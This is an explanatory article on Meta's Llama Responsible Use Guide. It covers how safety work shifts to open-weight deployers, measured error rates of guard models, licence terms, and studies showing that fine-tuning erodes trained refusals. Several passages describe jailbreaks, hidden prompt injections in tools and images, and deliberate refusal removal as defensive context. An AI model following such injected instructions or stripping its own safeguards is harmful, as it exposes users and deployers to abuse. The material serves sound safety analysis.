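# Meta's Llama Responsible Use Guide and the safety duties of open-weight deployers

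## Llama's open weights and the origin of the guide

The Responsible Use Guide is Meta's guidance for people who build products on Llama, its family of large language models. Meta first published the guide with Llama 2 in July 2023 and has revised it several times, renaming the Llama 4 edition the Developer Use Guide. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download a copy of Llama's weights. When a business runs that copy on its own computers, Meta is not involved in the product, and much of the practical work of making it safe falls to the business.

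### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the probabilities for a given text. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the post that announced the first Llama, lists four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters.

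Pretraining sets the weights. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and a computer adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the two largest versions of the first Llama. Few organisations can afford this, which is a large part of why people want weights that someone else has trained. Meta estimated that training Llama 2 took about as much electricity as 70 homes use in a year, according to *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary on the guide by the US think tank New America.

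Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a model to summarise contracts, or to refuse requests for help with a crime. The process adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but is much shorter. A refusal that Meta has trained into Llama is a model-level safeguard. It exists only as particular values of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can alter it by training the model further. System-level safeguards, such as a filter on what users type, are separate from the weights and work only if whoever runs the model installs them.

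"Open weights" means that anyone can download, run and modify a model's parameters. Meta usually calls Llama "open source", but its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* answers the question of whether Llama is open source by describing "a bespoke commercial license" that restricts use.

### Who handles the model

Up to four parties are involved in releasing and using an open-weight model. The releaser, Meta in Llama's case, trains the model and publishes the weights. A host stores the weights for download or runs them for paying customers, as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face do with Llama. A deployer builds a product on the weights, such as a shop's customer-support chatbot, and the end users are the people who use that product, such as the shop's customers. One party can fill several roles. A hobbyist who runs Llama on a laptop is both deployer and end user, and Meta is also a deployer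 when it puts its models into its Meta AI assistant.

Meta's guide calls the deployer the "developer", which causes confusion because laws often use that word for the company that made the model. Some hosts also use it that way. For example, Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists Meta as the "Model developer".

A maker's control over its model depends on where the model runs. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls, and users reach it through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). OpenAI can therefore monitor requests, close the accounts behind a fraud campaign, and patch the model when someone finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards. When the first Llama appeared, Google and Microsoft also kept their newest models behind such interfaces, "ostensibly to control instances of misuse", as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language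 Model Leaks Online* put it.

A downloaded Llama model runs without a connection to Meta and stays the same until its holder changes it. Meta states in its FAQ that it "cannot access, view, or use" users' inputs and outputs unless they send them to Meta or publish them. A hospital or law firm may well choose Llama for that reason, but the same lack of access means that Meta has no logs in which to notice abuse and no account to close. Meta can publish a corrected model but cannot make anybody install it. For instance, it no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and points people to Llama 3.3 70B instead, but copies already downloaded still work.

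A deployer who rents Llama on Azure also gets Microsoft's content filters and may have to accept Microsoft's terms. As the host, Microsoft rather than Meta then has some of the control that a company has over a closed model, though the deployer can still leave and run the weights elsewhere.

### The Llama 1 leak

Meta released the first version of Llama (then spelled LLaMA) on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

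The arrangement lasted about a week. On a Friday in early March, somebody posted a torrent link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents share files directly among users' computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then open to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. The company also said it would continue open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

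Meta's remaining tool was copyright law. Meta complained to the code-hosting site GitHub in its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, and GitHub applied the complaint to a whole network of 403 repositories. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned the site's users against uploading the weights. Such measures make a model harder to find but don't remove copies on private disks or in torrents.

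Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. CyberScoop was more measured, judging that fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill, though spam and disinformation would take much less.

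### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections the release had. They added that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk beforehand.

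In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open access lets outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed development could entrench a few large firms. They also granted that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing. But they argued that, "at least at this stage", a company can update and control a centralised model better than an open one when abuse occurs. As evidence, they cited a test prompt requesting a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused to write it and LLaMA complied. The comparison is a little uneven, since ChatGPT was a finished product with safety training and LLaMA was a pretrained model for researchers. But that gap worried the senators, because the leak had put the unprotected model into general circulation.

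The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked what risk assessments Meta had made before release, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and what it had done in training to prevent abuse. They also asked, among other things, whether Meta was tracking what people did with LLaMA after the release and whether its policies had changed. They wanted to know whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted test environment instead of full access, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model should not be public at all. They requested documentation like that published by OpenAI for GPT-4. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data.

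Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to the whole open-source AI community, while Congress was prioritizing AI regulation. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the outlet beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Within weeks, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported that Meta was preparing a version that businesses could use.

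### Llama 2 and the guide's purpose

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023) announced that the model was free for research and commercial use through Azure, Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face and other providers. Meta published the weights of a pretrained version and a version fine-tuned for conversation, and applied its safety training to the conversational one. Meta said that its own staff and outside contractors had "red-teamed" that version, attacking it with hostile prompts to find its weak points.

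Meta released the weights with a research paper, an acceptable use policy and the Responsible Use Guide. The paper described the training and its known shortcomings. The policy, which the licence requires users to follow, listed forbidden uses; Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) gave illegal activity, harassment and fraud as examples.

Meta released this package six weeks after the senators' letter. The launch post mentions neither the letter nor the leak, so the timing at most suggests that the package was a reply. The package did cover part of what the senators had asked for, including safety work during training and fuller documentation. But Meta gave no rule in the post for when it would withhold a model, and it could not track end use because it had chosen to let people download the weights. It cited the more than 100,000 people who had requested access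 to Llama 1 as evidence of demand. Meta also argued that openness is safer because a whole community can stress-test a model and fix its problems quickly. This argument is stronger for testing than for fixing, because a fix in the next version does not change copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

The stated purpose of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) is to support deployers with "resources and best practices" for products built on language models. Meta wrote that its licence prohibits certain uses, "but developers who leverage foundation models will also play a critical role" in responsible deployment. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt.) Later, the guide states more directly that developers, who choose the use case, "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case" and for applying best practices to ensure safety.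 Developers who start from the pretrained model have more to do, and Meta recommends fine-tuning it to make unsafe outputs less likely.

Meta left so much of the work to deployers partly for technical reasons. It argued that some mitigations early in development can damage the model's later performance and even its safety, and that deployers can handle some risks better once they know what the product is for. No single setting in the weights suits every product. In an example from New America's commentary, a chatbot for a personnel department would presumably exclude descriptions of body parts, which a medical chatbot needs.

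The guide is advisory. Meta presented it as an outline of "common approaches" that deployers should consider in light of their own market, and left each company to decide what to adopt through its own legal and risk-management processes. In the FAQ, Meta makes the models available "subject to" the licence and the acceptable use policy, but says only that deployers "should also take advantage of" the guide. New America thought that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in deployers, and found the text so frustratingly unspecific that even a well-meaning team might struggle to act on it. Meta (2023) nevertheless cited the guide and the research paper as evidence of its "thoughtful and careful approach" in its response to the UK government ahead of the AI Safety Summit in late 2023.

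### Editions from 2023 to 2026

Meta reissued the guide a month after the first edition. The August version, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), differs mainly in an addendum on Code Llama, a model for programming. The Llama 3 edition, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), followed in April 2024. It introduced the division into model-level and system-level safety, and described Llama as part of a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". Meta also changed its 2023 statement that deployers "will similarly need to ensure" that their products are safe to say that they "will have more power to ensure" it.

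The July 2024 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, for Llama 3.1, added advice on tool use (letting the model call other software, such as a web search) and on work in several languages. The September 2024 edition, for Llama 3.2, added coverage of image reasoning. The sentence that makes developers responsible for assessing risks is the same in every edition from July 2023 to September 2024.

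With Llama 4, in April 2025, the document became Meta's *Developer Use Guide* and gained material on reasoning and on agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Meta still "recommends following" it. Llama is no longer Meta's main model line, but on 22 September 2026 Meta still listed the guide under "Safety" on a developer site that now mostly covers the newer Muse models.

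## What the guide tells deployers to do

In the July 2023 guide, Meta divides the work on a product into four stages. The deployer chooses a use case, fine-tunes the model for it, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and gives users notice and a way to report problems.

### Choosing a use case

Meta assumes that most deployers already have a product in mind, such as customer support or an internal productivity tool. Their first task is to work out whom the product could harm, including people who never use it. Meta suggests an internal risk assessment process, informed by surveys, interviews with potential users and market analysis of similar products. It refers deployers to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and NIST, the US standards agency, for general principles. Meta's *Developer use guide resources*, a companion page to the newer guide, also refers them to the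 EU's AI Act.

This stage takes judgement more than technical skill, and the guide offers little help with it. Meta doesn't rank uses by danger or specify when a use is too risky to pursue. A firm planning a mental-health app gets the same instructions as a shop that wants to answer delivery questions.

### Fine-tuning the model

The 2023 guide divides fine-tuning into four steps. First, the deployer writes a content policy, which sets out what the product may and may not produce. Meta asks deployers to fit the policy to their sector, the law in their region and the age of their users. Annotators later use the policy to label training data, and it also determines what the filters block.

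The deployer then collects examples that resemble the product's real use, cleans them and splits them into training, validation and test sets. A product for a non-English market needs enough examples in the local languages. Meta recommends checking the data for bias but warns against deleting everything objectionable, because that can weaken later safeguards. It also warns that annotators' own opinions can influence the labels. The companion page has more practical advice, such as including plenty of task-specific examples in the annotators' instructions and having two or three people review each item.

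For the training itself, Meta describes several techniques:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples that people have annotated for helpfulness and safety.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and further training then adjusts the main model to score higher. A variant uses the language model itself to produce some of the rankings.
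- In safety context distillation, the deployer puts an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts and collects the answers. Training on those answers teaches the model to associate hostile prompts with safe responses.

Last, the deployer evaluates the result on examples kept out of training, using automatic benchmarks, human raters or another language model as the judge. Meta also recommends red teaming by people from varied backgrounds, with subject experts to judge the answers, and repeating the tests regularly. Deployers who train on personal data should check whether the model has memorised any of it.

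This stage needs data, computing power, annotators and people who know how to train models, which makes it the most demanding for a small company. Meta concedes that having people label test results "can be expensive", and that safeguards trained into a model "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted", even after rigorous design and testing. This is partly why the third stage includes filters.

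### Filtering inputs and outputs

The deployer can't control what users type, so Meta recommends checking messages before they reach the model. A prompt filter can block a message or return a fixed reply. The deployer can also steer the answer by adding context or constraints to the user's message, which Meta calls prompt engineering. For outputs, a blocklist stops any response that contains a forbidden phrase, and a classifier evaluates the meaning of the whole response. Meta also suggests reviewing samples by hand and setting consequences for users who repeatedly break the rules.

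The guide acknowledges the drawbacks of filtering. Blocklists are easy to build but crude, since a sexually suggestive word may also be an ordinary medical term. Classifiers work better but are harder to make. Prompt filters restrict what users can do with the product, and Meta asks deployers to weigh that restriction against the safety benefit. Filters should cover every language used where the product is available. Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on English and told deployers to evaluate any safeguard carefully in other languages.

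In 2023 Meta had few tools of its own to offer deployers for this stage. The resources it listed included Microsoft's Azure filters, a public list of offensive words and a classifier for sensitive topics.

### Notice, feedback and reporting

Once the product is live, users should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Meta is unusually firm that deployers "should neither claim nor imply that an AI agent is human". Most of its other recommendations are optional, such as telling users whether their responses may become training data and publishing a system card that explains how the product works.

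Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are enough to start collecting feedback, though a free-text box can reveal unexpected problems. The deployer then has to monitor how often users report outputs, read the reports and use them to improve the model, which takes staff time for as long as the product runs. Meta also lists addresses where deployers can report faults in the model, risky output, security bugs and violations of the acceptable use policy. Meta cannot see the deployer's logs, so it depends on these reports to learn what goes wrong.

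### Changes in later editions

Meta reorganised the stages in April 2024, when it introduced the division between model-level and system-level safety. Fine-tuning became "model-level alignment" and filtering became "system-level alignment". Meta also moved the content policy from the fine-tuning stage to the first. This makes sense because a deployer who never fine-tunes still needs to decide what a filter should block.

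The same edition added a passage on the trade-off between alignment and helpfulness, which Meta kept in the July 2024 guide. "Alignment" here means only that the model's output conforms to the content policy. Any system that sorts content into acceptable and unacceptable will let some bad content through (false negatives) and block some good content (false positives). If the deployer makes the system stricter, false negatives fall and false positives rise.

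Meta gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates when the policy forbids helping with scams. Refusing is the safest answer under the policy but the least useful, while a detailed explanation could help a student or a fraudster. A model strict enough to refuse may also refuse to explain how to protect yourself from identity theft. Meta concludes that avoiding the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is "probably impossible" and leaves deployers to decide how to balance the two. A given model or filter does face this trade-off at a given time, but a better filter can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals at once.

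Meta's change from "will similarly need to ensure" to "will have more power to ensure" fits this emphasis on choice. In the 2023 sentence, "similarly" referred to the safety measures Meta was taking in its own products, so deployers had the same task. By July 2024, the sentence followed a remark about empowering deployers to balance trade-offs, and it described a power rather than a duty. Still, the change is mainly one of tone, because Meta kept the separate sentence that makes developers responsible for assessing risks.

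Elsewhere the language became stricter. In April 2024 Meta said that deployers who wanted product-specific safeguards "should explore" system-level options, and in July it said they "should leverage" them. In the Llama 4 model card, as quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas, Meta describes its guard tools as protections "that developers should deploy".

The July 2024 guide also gave deployers specific duties for new capabilities:

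- **Tools.** Meta makes deployers responsible for connecting the model to outside services and expects them to check the integrity of those services. Text that comes back from a tool may break the content policy or contain hidden instructions to the model, so deployers should screen it before it reaches the user.
- **Languages.** Meta supported eight languages in Llama 3.1. The model may write fluently in a ninth without any safety testing in it, so fluency can mislead a deployer. Meta says that deployers "must ensure" full support for any language they use, and suggests a filter to block the others.
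- **Code.** Deployers should test whether the model will write malware or insecure code. Meta calls them "ultimately responsible" for suitable safeguards. Much of this advice dates from the August 2023 addendum on Code Llama.

In September 2024, Meta released the first Llama models that could interpret images and made deployers responsible for filtering out illegal uploads. Deployers should also restrict queries that would reveal a person's identity, health or demographic details from a picture, unless they have a legal right to that information. An image can also contain written instructions that a text filter would miss.

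For Llama 4, Meta added considerations for building agents and using the model's reasoning, along with more system-level practices. Agents make the earlier advice on tools more important because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may send an email or delete a file, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot might.

### How the guard models fit into a product

Meta now supplies several tools for the filtering stage. Its guard model, Llama Guard, is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists five versions, from a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 in 2023 to the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 in 2025. Meta (2025) presented Llama Guard 4 as a customisable tool for text and images.

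A deployer can run Llama Guard twice in each exchange. As Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, the first check covers the user's message alone. If it passes, the main model writes a response, and the second check covers the message and response together, because the message affects what the response means. For each check, the deployer's software sends Llama Guard the conversation and a list of forbidden categories. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The software then acts on the result, for example by sending a fixed apology.

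Llama Guard's 14 standard categories include violent crimes, privacy, self-harm, elections and abuse of code interpreters. Another covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which a medical chatbot could hardly avoid giving. Meta says deployers can rewrite the categories to suit their product. But *TRACE* marks every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for user-defined risk categories, so a deployer who edits the list should test whether the edits work. *TRACE* also records that Llama Guard does not explain its verdicts, which makes its mistakes harder to diagnose.

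Prompt Guard has the narrower job of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in other material such as a web page. The second version comes in sizes of 86 million and 22 million parameters and labels each text benign or malicious, according to Hugging Face. Models this small need little compute to check every message and every document that a tool returns. Prompt Guard isn't a substitute for Llama Guard, because a plainly worded request for help with a crime may contain neither a jailbreak nor an injection.

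Code Shield checks code the model writes and can block insecure code before it gets into a company's software. LlamaFirewall, which Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is meant for agents. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on the release, lists three kinds of attack that LlamaFirewall addresses: jailbreaks, attempts to change an agent's goal, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in generated code. The code and models are free for projects with up to 700 million monthly users.

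These tools leave deployers with less to build, but someone still has to install, configure and test them. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends checking all inputs and outputs, warns that there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail", and advises deployers to combine Meta's tools with others.

### Measured error rates

Llama Guard 4 misses a good deal of harmful content, according to Meta's own figures, which Hugging Face published in its launch post. The table shows these figures alongside results from two outside tests. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with other guard models and with general-purpose language models doing the same job. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on jailbreaks collected from real use and measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless prompts.

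| System | Test | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Hugging Face, English | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hugging Face, multilingual | 43% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hugging Face, single image | 41% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hugging Face, several images | 61% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | *GuardrailAgent*, real-world jailbreaks | 54% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *Safety-Flag* | 65.5% | 4.8% |
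| WildGuard 7B | *Safety-Flag* | 89.1% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | *Safety-Flag* | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| General-purpose models (average) | *Safety-Flag* | 81.8% | 32.9% |

In English, Llama Guard 4 caught 4 percentage points more harmful content than Llama Guard 3, and its false alarm rate was 3 points lower. In the multilingual results, it missed more than half of the harmful content, and its detection rate was 2 points lower than Llama Guard 3's. Meta's documentation says the text part of a prompt should be in English and leaves deployers to test other languages.

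The *Safety-Flag* results show a trade-off between catching harmful content and flagging harmless content, so none of these filters is best for every product. WildGuard caught far more harmful content than Llama Guard 3 but flagged nearly three times as much harmless content. ShieldGemma was slightly more lenient than Llama Guard 3 and missed about half of the harmful items.

Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate ranges from 11% in Meta's English test to 0.1% in *GuardrailAgent*. The most likely reason is the choice of harmless examples, since innocent questions about drugs or weapons will set off a filter more often than requests for a recipe. *GuardrailAgent* also found that Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranged from 49% to 100% across ten types of attack. The paper's comparison isn't entirely disinterested, because its main purpose was to present a rival defence, which caught 87.5% of the real-world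 jailbreaks with 1.6% false alarms.

Performance also varies by subject. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, an earlier model that handles images, gives a score for each category. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine missed content and false alarms. The model scored 0.995 on indiscriminate weapons but only 0.698 on child exploitation. Prompts were also harder to classify than responses, because the meaning of a question such as "how do I buy this" depends entirely on the picture that comes with it.

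### Example: a support chatbot

Suppose a small online furniture shop builds a support chatbot on Llama. The shop limits the bot to questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and writes a short content policy. It uses the version Meta has already fine-tuned for conversation, so it does little or no training. It filters incoming messages, tells customers they are talking to an AI system and puts a report button under each answer.

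The following figures are illustrative. The chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.5%, or 500, are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages (500) | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless messages (99,500) | 1,990 | 97,510 |

The filter blocks 2,440 messages, and about 82% of them are harmless. The filter is fairly accurate, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. Spending one minute checking each blocked message would take about 41 hours of staff time a day. A small shop would more likely show customers whose messages were blocked an apology and an email address, and lose some of their goodwill.

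The 50 missed messages may lead to fewer than 50 harmful answers, since Llama may refuse some of them. The shop could also filter the responses, as Meta advises. If that second filter performed as well as the first and made its mistakes independently, and if Llama refused nothing, only 5 harmful exchanges would get through. But the second filter would also block about another 1,950 harmless ones. In practice, two checks by the same guard model will probably miss some of the same harmful exchanges, so the gain would be smaller.

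The published error rates vary too much to give the shop a good idea of what to expect. At the rates from Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 would stop 345 of the 500 harmful messages and block 10,945 harmless ones. At the rates from *GuardrailAgent*, it would stop 270 harmful messages and block about 100 harmless ones. The shop therefore has to test the filter on its own traffic. A random sample of 1,000 messages would give a reasonable estimate of the false alarm rate but would contain only about five harmful messages. To find out what the filter misses, the shop would have to write or collect hostile prompts, which is the red teaming that Meta describes under fine-tuning.

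## How responsibility passes to deployers and where the transfer fails

Most of what Meta asks of a deployer such as the furniture shop is advice. The binding terms are in Llama's licence and acceptable use policy, which mainly settle who bears the risk and which uses Meta forbids.

### Advice and contract

In the guide, Meta makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their use case. *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), Meta's model card (information page) for a small Llama model, states just as firmly that developers are "always expected" to deploy it safely and responsibly. Neither document sets a penalty. A shop that deploys Llama without a filter has ignored Meta's advice, but that alone doesn't break its contract with Meta.

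The contract is the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or simply by using or distributing the model. Several terms move risk to that person, the licensee:

- **Warranty.** Meta supplies the model "as is", with no warranty unless the law requires one. The licensee is "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is appropriate to use, and assumes the risks of using it and its outputs.
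- **Liability.** Meta accepts no liability for lost profits or for indirect, consequential or punitive damages.
- **Indemnity.** If someone else brings a claim against Meta over the licensee's use of Llama, the licensee must cover Meta's losses.
- **Termination.** Meta may end the licence if the licensee breaks any term. The licensee must then delete the model, but the disclaimers of warranty and liability stay in force.

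If the shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions for repairing a gas heater and the injured customer sues Meta, Meta could ask the shop to pay under the indemnity. The customer never agreed to the licence, so it doesn't determine whether they can sue Meta.

Such terms are common. Meta used the same "solely responsible" clause in its 2023 Llama 2 licence. ConductAtlas' *Licensee assumes all risks of use* (2026) found it still in place on 4 October 2026, and counted similar clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

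The licence incorporates the acceptable use policy, so breaking the policy breaks the contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids crime, harassment, malware, military uses and fraud, among other things. It also turns a few of the guide's recommendations into obligations. For example, deployers may not present Llama's output as human-made, and must tell end users about any known dangers of their system.

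The policy also forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, from April 2024, has no such ban, but the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 already included it that September. The ban covers only intentional acts, so a company that weakens the model's refusals by accident does not break it.

None of these terms requires a deployer to test a product or install a filter. The closest is a promise not to "allow others to use" Llama for forbidden purposes. A deployer that knowingly tolerates fraud on its service might break this promise, but Meta doesn't explain how much checking the promise requires.

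### The criticism and Meta's reply

Tim Boucher, who reviewed the first policy on a personal blog in July 2023, called it "a back-handed way of passing the buck". Boucher argued that language models routinely invent false information, so by banning disinformation Meta was asking people not to use the system for what it naturally does. Boucher thought Meta should have tried to "design unwanted functions out of the system" instead, and complained that Meta expected others to disclose known dangers but disclosed none itself.

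Some of this criticism is unfair, because the disinformation rule is about intentional deception rather than ordinary errors, and Meta did describe Llama 2's known shortcomings in the research paper it released with the model. But Boucher was right that a rule about use doesn't change the model. Boucher still thought releasing the weights was probably the right decision.

New America's Open Technology Institute made a narrower complaint in November 2023. It accepted that deployers should imagine how people might abuse their product, try to abuse it themselves and guard against what they find: "It is a lot to ask, but it is not too much." But it wanted more help for them, such as worked examples of hypothetical products. It also thought Meta had neglected one of the best precautions, a narrow use case. A chatbot that answers only questions about colleges can reject everything else, so its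 makers have far fewer dangers to think about.

The harshest criticism came a year later, in Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*. The article pointed out that Meta's "safety layer" is an optional download, argued that the use policy "has no teeth", and called the safeguards "theatre, designed to provide political cover". It objected that Meta described these measures to Congress and the press as if they gave the company control over how people used Llama. It did not object to open weights as such, and allowed that their benefits might well outweigh their drawbacks.

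Meta justifies the arrangement largely by arguing that only the deployer knows who will use a product and for what. If Meta trained Llama to refuse questions about drug doses, the model would be a poor tool for hospital pharmacists, but without that training, a homework app for children would need its own protection.

New America, although a critic, gave an example that supports Meta's other argument, that some safety measures do harm if applied too early. If a team removed all violent language from the foundation model, the model might no longer recognise violence and so be unable to follow a later instruction to reject violent questions.

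Meta does some of the safety work itself. It trains its conversational models to refuse some requests and releases its guard models for free. Meta's *Responsible AI* adds that the company followed the guide's main steps when it built its Meta AI assistant.

This reply is convincing for risks that vary by product. It is much weaker for risks such as help with building a biological weapon. Hardly any product should give that help, so Meta does not need a deployer's knowledge of the context to address it. The reply also depends on deployers being willing and able to make their products safe, which only some are.

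### Careful deployers and the effects of fine-tuning

A careful deployer who uses Llama unchanged, for a narrow purpose and with a filter, can probably follow most of the guide without specialist staff. This is harder for a deployer who fine-tunes the model, and fine-tuning can undo Meta's safety training without the deployer noticing. In the July 2023 guide, Meta wrote that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". It can do this when the training data include safety examples, but ordinary product data may weaken the model's existing safeguards.

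Three months after the guide came out, Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that training on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe, though less so than training on harmful examples did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data can partly remove a model's safety training, and that it makes evaluations less consistent. A deployer who runs a single test may therefore get a misleading result.

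Part of the explanation is that safety training seems to be shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises evidence that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. Further training can therefore disturb it while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage, and few deployers would think to check their data for such formatting. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safety training lasted better when the releaser's safety data were less similar to the deployer's data. A deployer controls only its own data, so how well the safeguards last is partly up to Meta.

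The best evidence on models that people have published comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which compared public derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B from Hugging Face with Meta's instruction-tuned version on five sets of harmful requests and attacks. The eight models compared scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety, on a scale where 100 is safest. These included Meta's pretrained model, which never had the same safety training, and a model whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals. The other six scored an average of 3.3 points lower.

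| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Publisher documents safety | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | Yes | −14.2 |
| Calling other software | No | −5.7 |
| Writing code | No | −3.1 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| Generating API calls | Yes | −1.1 |
| Following instructions with step-by-step reasoning | No | +6.2 |

The largest loss was in a model trained on a content-safety dataset, so even a deployer who is trying to improve safety can't assume that fine-tuning has preserved it. Without that model, the average loss is only about 1 point. Among four fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, the average safety score did not fall. The tests gave every model the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and deployers who write different instructions may get different results. The audit suggests that well-meant fine-tuning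 often does little damage but occasionally does a lot, and that deployers need to test each new version to find out which.

Tools for this are improving. *Safety Direction Adapter* is itself a repair method that makes a small change to the weights without retraining. It raised the Llama models' safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, with little effect on needless refusals or general ability. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this kind of damage, describes the developer who did the fine-tuning as "best positioned" to do both, which supports Meta's view of who should do the work. But *SafeTune* is free only for purposes such as research and audit, so a business would need a commercial licence and someone able to use the library. For a small company without such staff, not fine-tuning is usually safer.

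### Careless deployers and missing safeguards

Meta has counted on deployers to add protection. Its researchers found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time in one test. According to Transformer, they wrote that they expected people to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments".

The public record gives little reason to expect that of all deployers. Han and Takahashi collected 1,253 derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and 3,353 of Llama 3.1 8B from Hugging Face. They filtered the descriptions by keyword, then used a language model to judge whether each remaining one mentioned any safety aim or measure. Only 60 of the 1B derivatives (5%) and 324 of the 8B derivatives (10%) had descriptions that did. These figures overstate how many deployers describe safety work, because some of the descriptions counted are about removing refusals.

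*RiskRAG* (2025), which covers Hugging Face models of every kind, reports that about 64,000 of 450,000 model cards had a section on risks in July 2024. Only 2,672 of those sections were unique, so most publishers who included one had evidently copied it.

The most popular models appear better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models and found safety information for 75% and an acceptable use policy for 21%. Meta was among the companies that wrote most about safety. However, the researchers counted keywords, and many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, with no description of how the model was tested.

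Documentation is a rough guide to behaviour. Many derivatives are experiments that never become products, and a company can filter its chatbot carefully without describing the filter on Hugging Face. In the table above, the three models with documented safety measures lost more on average than the three without, though six models are too few to show a pattern.

A direct count of Llama products with working filters would be much better evidence, but Meta doesn't publish the data needed to make one. The December 2025 *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. Meta received no points on whether it names the main outside products that use its models or whether it states how much people use them.

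Meta's argument about context does not address careless deployers. They may well be the only people who know what their product is for, but nobody is safer for it if they never think about the risks. The refusals Meta trains into the model, unlike an optional filter, work without any action by the deployer, at least until fine-tuning weakens them.

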